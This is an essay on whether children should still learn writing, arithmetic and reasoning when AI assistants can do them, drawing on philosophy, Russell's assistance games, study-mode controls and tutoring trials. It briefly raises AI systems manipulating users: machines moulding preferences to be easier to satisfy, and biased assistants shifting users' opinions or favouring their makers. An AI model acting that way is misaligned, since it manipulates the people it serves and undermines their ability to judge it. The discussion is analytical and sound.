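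Feinberg knew about this circle. A person needs a self before she can determine her own life, and she can't have made that self without an earlier one to make it. Similarly, if a child's good consists partly in fulfilling her interests, and her parents help to create those interests, they can't consult her good to find out which interests to create. Feinberg answered that heredity and early experience give a child inclinations before anyone begins to educate her, and that her parents should respect them. Millum objects that parents often do better to work against these inclinations, as when they get a lazy child to exercise or a shy one to practise talking to people. Feinberg's answer would be little help with the daughter anyway, since no infant has an inborn inclination for or against drafting her own letters.

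Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains why the daughter's contentment is weak evidence. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which people form without noticing because the alternative is out of reach, and he argues that satisfying such preferences does not show that an arrangement is just. But he allows that a preference is less suspect if the person was free to choose the alternative. If the daughter could easily learn to write at thirty and still declined, her contentment would be stronger evidence.

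Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about decisions that will change the values of the person making them. He proposes that the person decide by giving some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. The book is about people choosing for themselves, and its method is hard to apply to a small child. She has almost no past or present values to include, so nearly all the weight falls on her future values, which depend on what her parents do. If each adult she could become would approve of her own upbringing, the method may favour whichever upbringing the parents choose.

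### Three tests on four skills

A parent who wants to escape this circle could ask three things about a skill. The simplest is whether the grown child will endorse her upbringing, which turns Dworkin's wager into a test. The parent could also ask people who have lived both with and without the skill which is better. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill similarly lets those who have experienced two pleasures decide between them, and Dworkin quotes him as saying elsewhere that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". Or, following Justice White, the parent could ask whether the child will need the skill to learn others later. Nobody has surveyed people on these questions, so the verdicts in the table are estimates from ordinary experience.

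| Skill | Would the grown child endorse her upbringing? | What would people who know both lives prefer? | Does later learning depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's way | Probably, with or without the skill | Divided, though most use a device | Hardly |
| Mental arithmetic | Probably, with or without the skill | Most let it lapse | Yes for number facts, no for rapid calculation |
| Reading | Yes if she can read; if she cannot, perhaps yes once AI reads everything aloud | To be able to read | Yes |
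| Judging an argument | Her answer proves little if she lacks the skill | Few people could tell | Yes, for almost everything |

Satellite navigation gives some idea of how people would judge the skill of finding one's way. Adults who grew up with the technology rarely seem to feel deprived. Most people who learned to use paper maps now follow a phone, but this is limited evidence in favour of dependence, because they have tried only the mother's life, in which a person has a skill and stops using it. To know the daughter's life, they would need to have grown up without the skill and acquired it later, and few adults set out to learn map-reading. Few people have made that comparison for most other skills either, which weakens the second test. This hardly matters for navigation, because so little other learning depends on it that a parent could in good conscience not teach it.

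The tests give different results for mental arithmetic. Many adults who were quick at it in school have let the skill lapse since they got calculators, apparently without regret, and those who were never quick seldom complain, so the first two tests suggest that parents could drop it. But a child who has to ask a machine for seven times eight has less attention left for the fractions problem that contains it, and one with no feel for the size of numbers won't notice that an answer is ten times too big. The third test therefore supports teaching number facts and rough estimation, but not multiplying three-digit numbers in one's head.

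For now, all three tests favour reading. People who learn to read as adults know both lives in the required sense, and they generally value reading, although those who enrol in classes already wanted to learn. An assistant that reads everything aloud could make the tests give different results. People who grew up with one might be as content without reading as most people are without shorthand, and not teaching it would then pass the first test. The other two tests would favour reading for longer, because a listener cannot easily skim a contract for the clause that matters or follow the layout of a proof, and a late learner could still report what she had been missing.

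Where the tests conflict, the third deserves the most weight, because researchers can investigate whether one skill helps people learn another without asking anyone to approve of her own childhood. But the test values skills only as means. By this test, a child who never learned to sing or draw would lose nothing, so parents who value singing or drawing for their own sake need another argument. The test's result also depends on how well adults can learn what they missed, which varies from skill to skill.

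The first two tests are hardest to apply to the skill of judging arguments. A woman who can't tell a good argument from a bad one can't assess the case for or against the way her parents raised her, so her approval is almost no evidence that they raised her well. Few people can compare life with and without the skill, since those who reason badly seldom know it at the time. Yet much other learning depends on this skill, because a learner has to decide which teachers, books and machines to believe. Rob Wiblin's worry that children might not learn enough to know what they want from an AI applies here too.

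This is also where Feinberg's defenders and critics come closest to agreeing. Jenny Murdoch, in a master's thesis on the open future, rebuilds the idea around the cognitive skills that let people reason well about how to live. Millum, who rejects Feinberg's derivation, accepts that children have a claim to develop into people who can make decisions in light of their own values. He thinks parents may shape a child's preferences in many ways, but that they wrong her if they leave her unable to think for herself. None of this requires her to be good at formal logic, and nobody has said how much skill is enough. A daughter who learns to judge arguments may also decide that her mother was wrong to make her write all those letters, in which case Dworkin's wager would be lost even though the mother had given her the skill she most needed.

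## The case that an aligned AI would make sure children learn

So far the mother has had to insist on writing practice herself, in a house where an assistant will write anything on request. An optimist would say that an aligned assistant would support her. Most people do not want their children to grow up helpless, so an AI that served people's wishes would sometimes refuse to do a child's work. Stuart Russell defends this view in 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, where he also sets out his fears about learning. He says that people "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled" and that a properly designed machine would take this into account. It might refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

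If he is right, much of the trouble described earlier goes away. A girl who skips mathematics because a machine does it better is making a sensible choice for herself, but an AI that held back with every child would not leave that choice to her. It would matter less that adults had lost their reason to teach, because the AI could teach instead, and children whose parents never had the skill would gain most.

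Shoelaces are an easy case, though. Parents stop tying them partly because they will not be at school to do it, whereas an assistant on the child's phone will be. The assistant would need some other reason to refuse, presumably that the child is better off being able to do the thing herself. Tying a bow also takes only a few weeks to learn, so the quarrel is soon over. Writing takes years, during which a child may ask for help thousands of times. (Many parents avoid even the shoelace quarrel by buying shoes with Velcro.)

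### How a machine could learn when to refuse

Russell bases his optimism on a mathematical model called an assistance game, which he summarises in *If We Succeed*. In the simplest version, a human and a machine share the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each set of preferences the human might have, and revises these probabilities as she chooses, asks or complains. Engineers usually give an AI a fixed objective, but a machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

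Suppose a nine-year-old has to write six sentences about a book. It is late, and she tells her AI assistant to write them. If the assistant aims to give her what she wants tonight, it has to estimate whether she just wants to be finished or wants to learn and is stuck. Suppose it starts by treating these as equally likely, and that children who want to be finished make this demand 90% of the time, while children who want to learn make it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants to be finished rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, so the assistant writes the sentences.

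Now suppose the AI serves the woman the girl will be at twenty-five. The girl's demand that it do her writing is almost no evidence of what that woman will want, because nearly every nine-year-old makes this demand sometimes, including those who grow up glad that they can write. The AI therefore has to rely on its prior. If that prior comes from today's adults, and nine in ten of them are glad they can write, the AI asks the girl what happens first in the book and waits for her to write a sentence.

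In the second calculation the girl's behaviour did not affect the result. Whoever supplied the prior decided it, although assistance games were attractive because the machine would learn from the person it serves. Russell sees the difficulty and asks whether a machine built in 2022 should help a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or as some average over time. An average does not help a child much. If the girl lives to eighty-five and every year counts equally, being nine makes up about one seventy-sixth of the life ahead of her, so her wish to go to bed would nearly always be outweighed.

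The machine also influences what the girl will want at twenty-five. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and a woman who has never cared about writing is easier to satisfy than one who wants to write well. Whether the machine wrote the sentences every night or always refused, she might grow up to think it had done right. Pettigrew's method has the same problem, and a better statistical model of the girl would not remove it.

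Two theoretical results that Russell cites are less reassuring when the human is a child. One is that a machine uncertain about someone's preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off. Suppose that making the girl write tonight is equally likely to benefit her by 4 units or harm her by 2. A machine that makes her write in either case gains her 1 unit on average. If she knows which case she is in, she will stop the machine only when writing would harm her, and the average gain rises to 2. But a tired nine-year-old will stop it in both cases and gain nothing, and giving the switch to her mother helps only if the mother isn't tired too. The result assumes that the person at the switch judges her own interests well. Researchers have extended assistance games to people who are irrational or unsure of their own preferences, but the machine then needs a model of how a child's choices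 go wrong.

The other result is that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will act to widen what she can do. This resembles a mathematical version of the right to an open future. But an assistant that writes whatever she asks for also widens what she can do, as long as she has it with her. Unless the designers count what she could do without the machine, the result doesn't support teaching her to write.

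### What present training rewards

Developers do not train today's chatbots by playing assistance games with them over a childhood. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's responses and developers train it to produce ones that people would rate highly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this method favours whatever satisfies people immediately. They point out that finishing a task instantly can remove the effort that learning requires. Given a choice between six finished sentences and a question about chapter one, the nine-year-old would probably choose the sentences, and her choice would not show whether she could write a paragraph a year later.

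*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 conversations in which university students rated ChatGPT's replies while working on their English writing. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the students were exploring ideas or just seeking answers. This is some evidence that ratings are unrelated to learning, which is not as bad as if higher ratings went with less learning.

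*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) also gives some reason to fear a penalty. In an introductory programming course, students felt less supported in completing their task when an assistant that answered with questions had full information about the problem. They may have been right, since they also seemed to understand the material less well afterwards. Asking only questions can be bad tutoring when the tutor knows exactly where the student is stuck.

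Denton and colleagues propose long-horizon alignment, which would train and judge AI systems by their effects over days, months and years. Developers would treat immediate usefulness and long-term welfare as separate objectives, find where they conflict, and decide how to balance them, rather than replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for them. The paper is a review and a proposal, so it does not include a system trained this way.

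They acknowledge several unsolved problems. Studies that follow people with diaries or repeated surveys are hard to run at scale, and they rarely show which feature of a model caused a change, because so much else happens in a person's life. The results usually arrive too late to influence how developers build the model. Somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts, over what period and by whose values, which raises concerns about paternalism.

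The delay is much longer with children. The girl will be twenty-five in sixteen years, and no developer can wait that long to find out whether a model taught her well. Developers would need an earlier sign, and the obvious one is how well a child performs without help some weeks after a lesson. The controlled trials of guided tutors measure something like this, with mixed results.

A badly chosen sign could be worse than none. Denton and colleagues describe how the companies behind recommendation feeds moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value, but mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the product. By that standard, a child who can't write a letter without her assistant would count as a success, because she keeps using it.

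Suppose developers solve all this and build an assistant that holds back at the right moments. Russell fears that people would choose machines slightly more helpful than the machines "would otherwise wish to be". Late on a school night, a family can choose the assistant that asks the child about chapter one or a rival that writes the sentences. The optimist can reply that the rival is not really aligned. That may be true by definition, but then showing that aligned AI would teach children does little to show that children will use it.

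### Who can switch the guidance off

AI companies already sell assistants with an optional setting that withholds quick answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced one that gives step-by-step guidance instead. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* mentions a Learning Mode in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. At first, study mode was a set of instructions given to the ordinary model, and CSUN's *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available* warned students at one Californian university that it could behave inconsistently. OpenAI said it planned to eventually train the behaviour into its main models. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* reports that the reviewer had the most trouble when asking for help with an argument essay, which is a concern if study mode is meant to teach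 children to write.

Users could turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation when it launched, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported, and they still can. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, this takes one press of the Backspace key on a desktop computer, and the mode may sometimes give a direct answer even when it is on.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users it believes are under eighteen in a separate version for teenagers. If a teenager seems to be using it to avoid doing an assignment, ChatGPT can show a reminder directing them to study mode. Parents who want more than a reminder have to link their account to their child's. The table draws on OpenAI's instructions for study mode and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

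| Control | Who sets it | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode | The user | Off | The user can remove it at any time |
| Study mode for new chats | A linked parent | Off | It governs only how a chat starts, and skips custom chatbots and project folders |
| Study hours | A linked parent or the teenager | Off | The same gaps, and it applies only at scheduled times |
| Quiet hours | A linked parent | Off | Nothing in ChatGPT, but it blocks hints as well as answers |
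| Required study mode | The administrator of some school and university accounts | Up to the institution | Custom chatbots, project folders and any other account |

OpenAI's instructions are inconsistent about whether study hours have replaced the older setting for new chats. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. The controls end when the teenager turns eighteen.

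A school can insist on guidance within its own accounts and a parent can encourage it, but a teenager who wants an answer can usually get one. The theory of assistance games recommends something close to this for adults, because an adult's decision to switch the guidance off is good evidence of what she wants. This arrangement also means that study mode mostly helps children who already want to learn or whose parents set it up for them. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that many of the most important learning features need a linked parent and that the settings can be tricky to find. Google's *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"* refers to a "5% problem", the risk that AI's benefits reach only the privileged or the most motivated.

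### How much students use the guidance

OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages test what they know, and more than 460 million messages a week about schoolwork in the United States at the busiest times of year. It gives no figure for study mode, which would be the most useful number. The two counts can't be compared to estimate how many pupils are practising, because one covers conversations worldwide and the other covers single messages in one country.

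Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* shows which AI tools pupils use in 1,454 American school districts. Securly sells monitoring software to schools, and these districts are its customers. Gemini and ChatGPT accounted for about three quarters of the conversations, Securly's school chatbot for 19.4%, and other educational AI tools for 4.7%. Some of the Gemini and ChatGPT conversations may have been in a guided mode, but the report does not count those separately.

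Students who do use a guided tutor often don't follow its guidance. Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations from university courses, 400 of them with guided tutors. They report that 49.0% of students' responses to guidance ignored it, 20.8% reworded the request to get round it, and 18.3% asked for the answer. These shares are hard to reconcile with the study's own resistance score, which averaged only about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they may describe how students resisted rather than how often. In one biochemistry course, students resisted a strict tutor twice as much as a more flexible one, but they used the strict tutor later in the semester, when they were closer to exams and probably more tired.

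The guidance may still have done some good. Students mainly explored ideas in 15.5% of conversations with the guided tools, compared with 2.0% of conversations with an unrestricted assistant. But students used the unrestricted assistant for weekly assignments in a computer science course, so the difference could be due to the course.

Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, found a similar pattern in 9,490 chats. They scored how far students went along with a tutor's guidance, from −1 for those who set their own agenda to +1 for those who followed the tutor. The average was between 0.59 and 0.80 in the collections that researchers use to test AI tutors, many of which use simulated students. It was about 0.3 in two of the three collections of real students using guided chatbots. The third averaged 0.68, but its compilers had selected examples of effective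 use. They do not think that ignoring guidance is always bad, since a student who has been stuck for hours may just need the answer. They think students do it because nobody is watching. A student who brushes aside a human tutor's question may feel rude or worry about looking incapable, but doesn't feel this with a chatbot.

The real students who used chatbots in these two studies were at university, except in the selected examples, which came from school-level mathematics exercises on Khan Academy. A nine-year-old might be more obedient, or worse at judging when she needs an answer.

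### What schools and governments require

School districts can restrict what pupils do with AI on school devices. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* explains that its software blocks or redirects requests that break a district's policy, which happened in about one conversation in five in the longer count. Such a policy could stop pupils from having AI write their essays, but it could just as easily target games or unsuitable topics, and it does not apply to phones at home.

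Laws about children and AI mostly address dangers other than children failing to learn. American privacy law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under thirteen. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Neither law obliges an AI to withhold the answer to a homework problem. China came closer in 2025, when its education ministry issued guidelines to schools under which primary pupils should not use open-ended AI text generators on their own.

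OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, so ChatGPT for Teens is not meant for younger children. But most American children aged 9 to 12 already use AI for schoolwork. The companies have designed their most careful settings for teenagers, who have already done most of their early practice in reading and writing.

### If children learn from machines and not from people

Suppose these problems can be solved and the optimist is right. The assistant refuses at the right moments, the daughter practises, and at twenty she writes better than her mother did. Her own children learn from an assistant too. The skill of writing has survived, but no person has taught it to another for two generations.

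Families handed much of their teaching to schools and books long ago, and few people learned algebra from their parents. Pupils still needed a person to notice and correct their mistakes, which a book can't do but an AI can. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes an early attempt to use an AI instructor during live university classes.

This outcome is much better than never-skilling. If the AI failed, millions of adults could still write, and they could show their children how. But they would have no experience of teaching, which is a largely tacit skill. A good teacher knows which of ten mistakes to mention first and when to let a child struggle. These adults would have to learn this by trial and error, although they could at least imitate the AI that taught them.

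A bigger change is who controls what children learn. When hundreds of thousands of people teach writing, their bad habits and fashions spread slowly, and a child who gets a poor teacher one year may get a good one the next. In an afternoon, a company could change how its assistant teaches millions of children to write. Even if the assistant is aligned, somebody has to decide whether it follows the wishes of parents, the government or the child. Denton and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI makes people's ideas more alike. If the same happened to lessons, children would have fewer ways of writing to learn from and improve on.

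Human teachers also show children that a skill matters to somebody. The daughter might write carefully for an assistant that never excuses her from it, but if Russell is right that children absorb preferences from the people around them, she could conclude that writing is something people do only for the machine. Denton and colleagues describe a related worry about shared memories. If people ask a chatbot about past events instead of reconstructing them by talking to each other, the way a community passes on its memories could change. They acknowledge that this is speculation so far.

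AI could also help people teach. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites research on Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggests replies to human tutors. The paper reports that these suggestions can lead tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers. A home version could make suggestions to the mother while she helped her daughter with the six sentences. The girl would learn to write from a person and the mother would get better at teaching, but the mother would have to give up some of the free evenings she got an assistant for.

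## The case that some lost skills are an acceptable price

The mother could also keep her free evenings. People who take this view expect every generation to drop some skills, as an earlier one dropped the slide rule, and to pick up others. They judge a person's abilities by what she can do with the tools she has, just as they would judge a carpenter with his saw. They would consider people enfeebled only if those people could do less overall, even with their tools.

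Keeping a skill takes time. An hour of writing practice on each of 190 school days for ten years comes to 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If an assistant will write a child's letters for the rest of her life, she could spend that year on the cello, on biology or with her friends.

### Tools as part of the mind

The most ambitious defence of this view draws on the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that thinking can happen partly outside the head. Players of the video game Tetris have to work out whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on screen takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits, which replaces work the brain would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call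 a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers extend their claim about processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the one about processes, but the case for dropping skills needs only the latter.

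If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing the daughter without her assistant is a little like testing someone after removing part of her brain. They make this comparison themselves, and add that children's brains develop to complement the tools they use in school. They don't discuss what parents should teach, but a defender can say that the daughter's ability to write very well with her assistant is the one that counts, even though she can't write alone.

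But Otto is an awkward model for the daughter. He had a working memory before his illness, which makes him more like the mother, and his notebook helps him only because he can read. He also wrote the entries himself. The daughter's assistant is closer to a secretary. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary might hold some of a person's beliefs, but having a secretary who drafts all her letters doesn't mean a company director knows how to write. Their argument shows that a person can do things with a tool that she can't do alone, but it doesn't show that being unable to do them alone is no loss.

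### Plato's complaint about writing

Defenders often cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, as an early false alarm. In it, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, an Egyptian king, as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that writing will make learners forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories. He adds that they will seem wise without being so, because they will have read a lot and understood little.

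Thamus was right that writing would weaken memory. He was talking about learners, so he was describing never-skilling, in which people never acquire a skill in the first place. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them illiterate, who could perform epics thousands of lines long. Lord later argued that the art declined as singers began to learn fixed texts from books.

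Thamus was wrong to think writing would do more harm than good. It let people consult far more than anyone could remember, and medicine and engineering depend on written records. Hardly anybody would give up writing to get the singers' memories back, but that preference proves little because nearly everyone who holds it grew up with writing and so is in the daughter's position. The benefits of medicine and engineering don't depend on that preference.

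His other worry, about people who only seem wise, applies better to AI than to books. A book stores an explanation, but the reader still has to understand it before she can use it to answer a new question. With an AI assistant, she can hand in a good answer without understanding the answer or the question.

### Education when nobody needs the skill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if machines did everything better, safely and for ever. He starts with a world in which machines do all the paid work, so schools no longer need to produce workers and could teach people to use their free time well, through conversation, art, music, nature, games and hobbies. He then imagines more advanced technology that also removes the practical reason for most things people do in their free time. For example, people would not need to study a language if a machine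 could put it directly into their brains.

Bostrom thinks people could still do things for their own sake, as many chess players do, or set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, such as running a marathon. Other people's wishes can also give people a purpose. If the daughter's grandmother wants a letter that the girl wrote herself, an assistant can't write it for her.

This argument supports leaving children untaught less than it may seem to. A school that prepared children for leisure would still have to teach them a great deal, because enjoying a difficult novel, for example, takes years of reading. In Bostrom's most advanced world, missing a skill in childhood would matter little only because an adult could acquire it instantly. An assistant that writes letters for an adult does not let her learn to write them instantly.

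### Delegating work and keeping the ability

The education researchers Yan and Gašević (2026) propose a compromise in *Agentivism*. They define learning as lasting growth in what a person can do, achieved partly by handing selected work to AI. Suppose the daughter has to complain to a landlord about a broken boiler. She decides what the letter should achieve, asks the assistant for a draft, checks it against the tenancy agreement, and reworks it until she can explain why each paragraph is there. A month later she writes to the council with less help. Yan and Gašević would say she had learned only if the second letter went well.

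The paper makes six testable predictions. One is that if learners mostly accept what the AI gives them, the quality of their assisted work will be a poor predictor of how well they later work alone. Another is that people who keep delegating without reworking the results will become worse at judging their own competence, even as they get more done. The paper cites studies that are consistent with these predictions but reports no new experiment.

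Agentivism supports much of the defenders' case. It does not tell learners to delegate as little as possible, so the daughter could leave her spelling to a machine for life. But it rejects the idea that performing well with the tool is enough. It also conflicts with Clark and Chalmers, who treat Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he trusts its entries automatically. Yan and Gašević think learning fails through that kind of trust. As the daughter checks her assistant more carefully, she learns more from it, but it becomes less like a part of her own mind.

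The compromise has gaps. Yan and Gašević say that a learner should manage with reduced support, but they don't say how much to reduce it, and a parent's answer will depend on how much she trusts the assistant to stay available. Checking a letter also requires some of the skill of writing one, so a child who delegates from the start may never be able to check well enough for the method to work.

### What happened with school calculators

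Pocket calculators are the best historical test, because people had the same fear about them and researchers ran experiments. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* described parents and teachers who worried that children would depend on the machines and never really learn to add or divide. Somewhere between 20% and 50% of American elementary classes used calculators to some extent. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wanted them in every mathematics class from the first grade.

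*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 529 effects on achievement and attitude from 79 research reports. Hembree and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the findings in a journal in 1986. Average students who used calculators alongside traditional lessons became better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic and problem solving than students who did not. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to harm basic skills. Students who used calculators also scored much higher on tests that allowed them, as one would expect.

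The fourth-grade result might mean that calculators do harm while children are still mastering written multiplication and division, or it might be chance. If calculators had no effect and someone tested thirteen grades separately at the usual 5% level, there would be about a 28% chance of falsely finding harm in at least one grade.

Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies also separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. When students had calculators in both lessons and tests, their computation and problem solving improved. When they had calculators only in lessons, the results were mixed, but calculators did not hold them back. The tests without calculators matter more here because they measure unassisted performance.

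Later evidence mostly agrees. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14. Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes its conclusion that calculators can improve pupils' ability to do arithmetic without them if teachers combine them with mental and other methods. Pupils taught this way probably also use calculators less. The review rates this evidence as strong, but it draws mainly on earlier meta-analyses, so it is not a new test. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the review, advises that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. In the United States, Johnny Lott, then president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, wrote that national test data from 1996 showed no loss of skill among calculator users.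 He thought the 2000 figures for fourth-graders needed careful examination.

These results come mostly from schools that kept teaching arithmetic, so they show what happens when children get a tool as well as the usual practice. Few schools have tried dropping the practice. Anthony Ralston proposed in an NCTM publication that children have calculators from kindergarten and do much more mental arithmetic in place of pencil-and-paper methods. An English project led by Hilary Shuard tried something similar in the late 1980s. Its teachers did not teach the standard written methods, and pupils could always use a calculator. In a small later comparison, Kenneth Ruthven found that older primary pupils from project schools were more likely than others to calculate in their heads. This supports the view that a school can drop a skill without harm, at least if it replaces it with something equally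 demanding.

### How an AI differs from a calculator

In the early 1980s, a national assessment asked American 13-year-olds how many buses an army would need for 1,128 soldiers if each bus held 36. About 70% did the division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer, 32. Many wrote "31 remainder 12". With a calculator, pupils would have seen 31.33, but they would still have had to read the problem, choose the operation and realize that they needed to round up. An AI can do all of these steps from a photograph of the page. Yan and Gašević observe that learners can now delegate planning, explanation and evaluation as well as drafting.

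So the calculator studies can't show that children would be fine if an AI did all the work between the question and the answer. Defenders can reply that schools could treat AI as they treated calculators, by teaching the basics first and keeping it out of some exams. England has barred calculators from its national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds since 2014. This approach is sensible, but it saves fewer of the 1,900 hours.

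### What would have to stay true

The tool has to stay available, though Clark and Chalmers argue that it need not be perfectly reliable, since brains also fail when people are asleep or drunk. But one person's sleep doesn't stop others from thinking, whereas one fault could cut millions of people off from the same assistant. Defenders can point out that cities already depend on water mains in this way, and keep engineers and reserve supplies instead of teaching every child to dig a well. This is a good answer for writing letters, which can usually wait a day, but a weaker one for judgement in an emergency.

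The tool also has to stay affordable. Hewlett-Packard's first pocket calculator cost $395 in 1972, but within about a decade basic calculators cost less than $10, and anyone who bought one owned it. Most people rent their AI from a company that can raise the price. The daughter can't threaten to go back to writing her own letters, as her mother could. Her best protection is competition, including from models that people can download and run on their own computers.

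Unlike a calculator, an assistant could favour its maker. Yan and Gašević cite evidence that a biased writing assistant can change its users' opinions. An aligned AI would not do this against its user's wishes, but somebody has to notice if it stops being aligned. Defenders can reply that patients can't check their surgeons either and rely on licensing and second opinions, so the daughter could ask a rival company's AI. That protects her as long as some people can still check the AIs, which is a reason for a minority to keep the skill, though she may not need it herself. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that altered her assistant without her consent might not be able to make up for it with a refund.

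Finally, the skills people drop must not be ones they need to learn the skills they keep. Shuard's project suggests that children can learn arithmetic without the standard written methods, but writing may be different. One of Clark and Chalmers's examples of extended thinking is a philosopher who thinks best by writing, developing her ideas as she goes. If the daughter's assistant does her writing, she may lose a way of thinking as well as the ability to write letters.

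A defender could answer that she will think by talking to the assistant instead. Socrates might have approved, because an assistant can answer questions, and he complains in the *Phaedrus* that a written text can't. But in most of Plato's dialogues Socrates asks the questions, and the other person has to work out the answers.

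## Controlled trials of students learning with AI

Developers can set up an AI to ask pupils guiding questions or to give them answers, and researchers have tried both in classrooms. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign pupils at random to work with or without an AI. The two groups then have similar numbers of keen and reluctant pupils, so if one group learns more, the AI is probably the reason.

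At the end of these trials, everyone takes a test without AI. This test is useful even if students will have AI assistants for life, because schoolwork is meant to teach them. A teacher who gives a twelve-year-old ten fraction problems doesn't need the answers and sets the problems only for what the child learns by doing them. Records of how people use AI cannot replace such a test. As Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they cover the tasks people do with AI and the results, but not whether people get better at doing those tasks alone.

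### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which took place in Turkey in 2023 with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without AI. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had an AI that gave answers like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had an AI tutor that guided them. Both AIs ran on GPT-4, but the researchers gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

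Practice grades were 48% higher with the answer-giving AI than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with the answer-giving AI scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, but the tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm. For example, if the group without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the answer-giving AI would have raised practice marks to about 44 and lowered exam marks to about 25. The tutor would have raised practice marks to about 68 and left exam marks at about 30.

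From the practice marks alone, a teacher would have thought both AIs were very successful. The students' own judgments were not much more reliable. Those with the answer-giving AI did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes an AI tutor for a university campus, warns against treating the trial's tutor result as evidence of improved learning.

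Bastani and colleagues think students used the answer-giving AI as a crutch. But that AI also got about half the problems wrong, because it lacked the solutions the researchers had given the tutor. The two AIs therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed, and wrong answers may have caused some of the harm.

Li, Liu and Ye found a similar reversal in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), a trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher during practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam. The search-engine group could look things up too, so access to help alone can't explain the lower exam scores. Students using a search engine usually still have to find the relevant page and apply it to the problem.

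### Effects within an hour

Even an AI that always gives correct answers can quickly reduce how well people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked 354 American adults to solve 15 fraction problems online, which took about 13 minutes. For the first 12, roughly half had the model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one. They then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had lost the AI solved fewer of these than people who had worked alone throughout (57% against 74%) and skipped more (20% against 11%).

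Researchers often express such gaps in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. The gap in problems solved was 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 33rd percentile.

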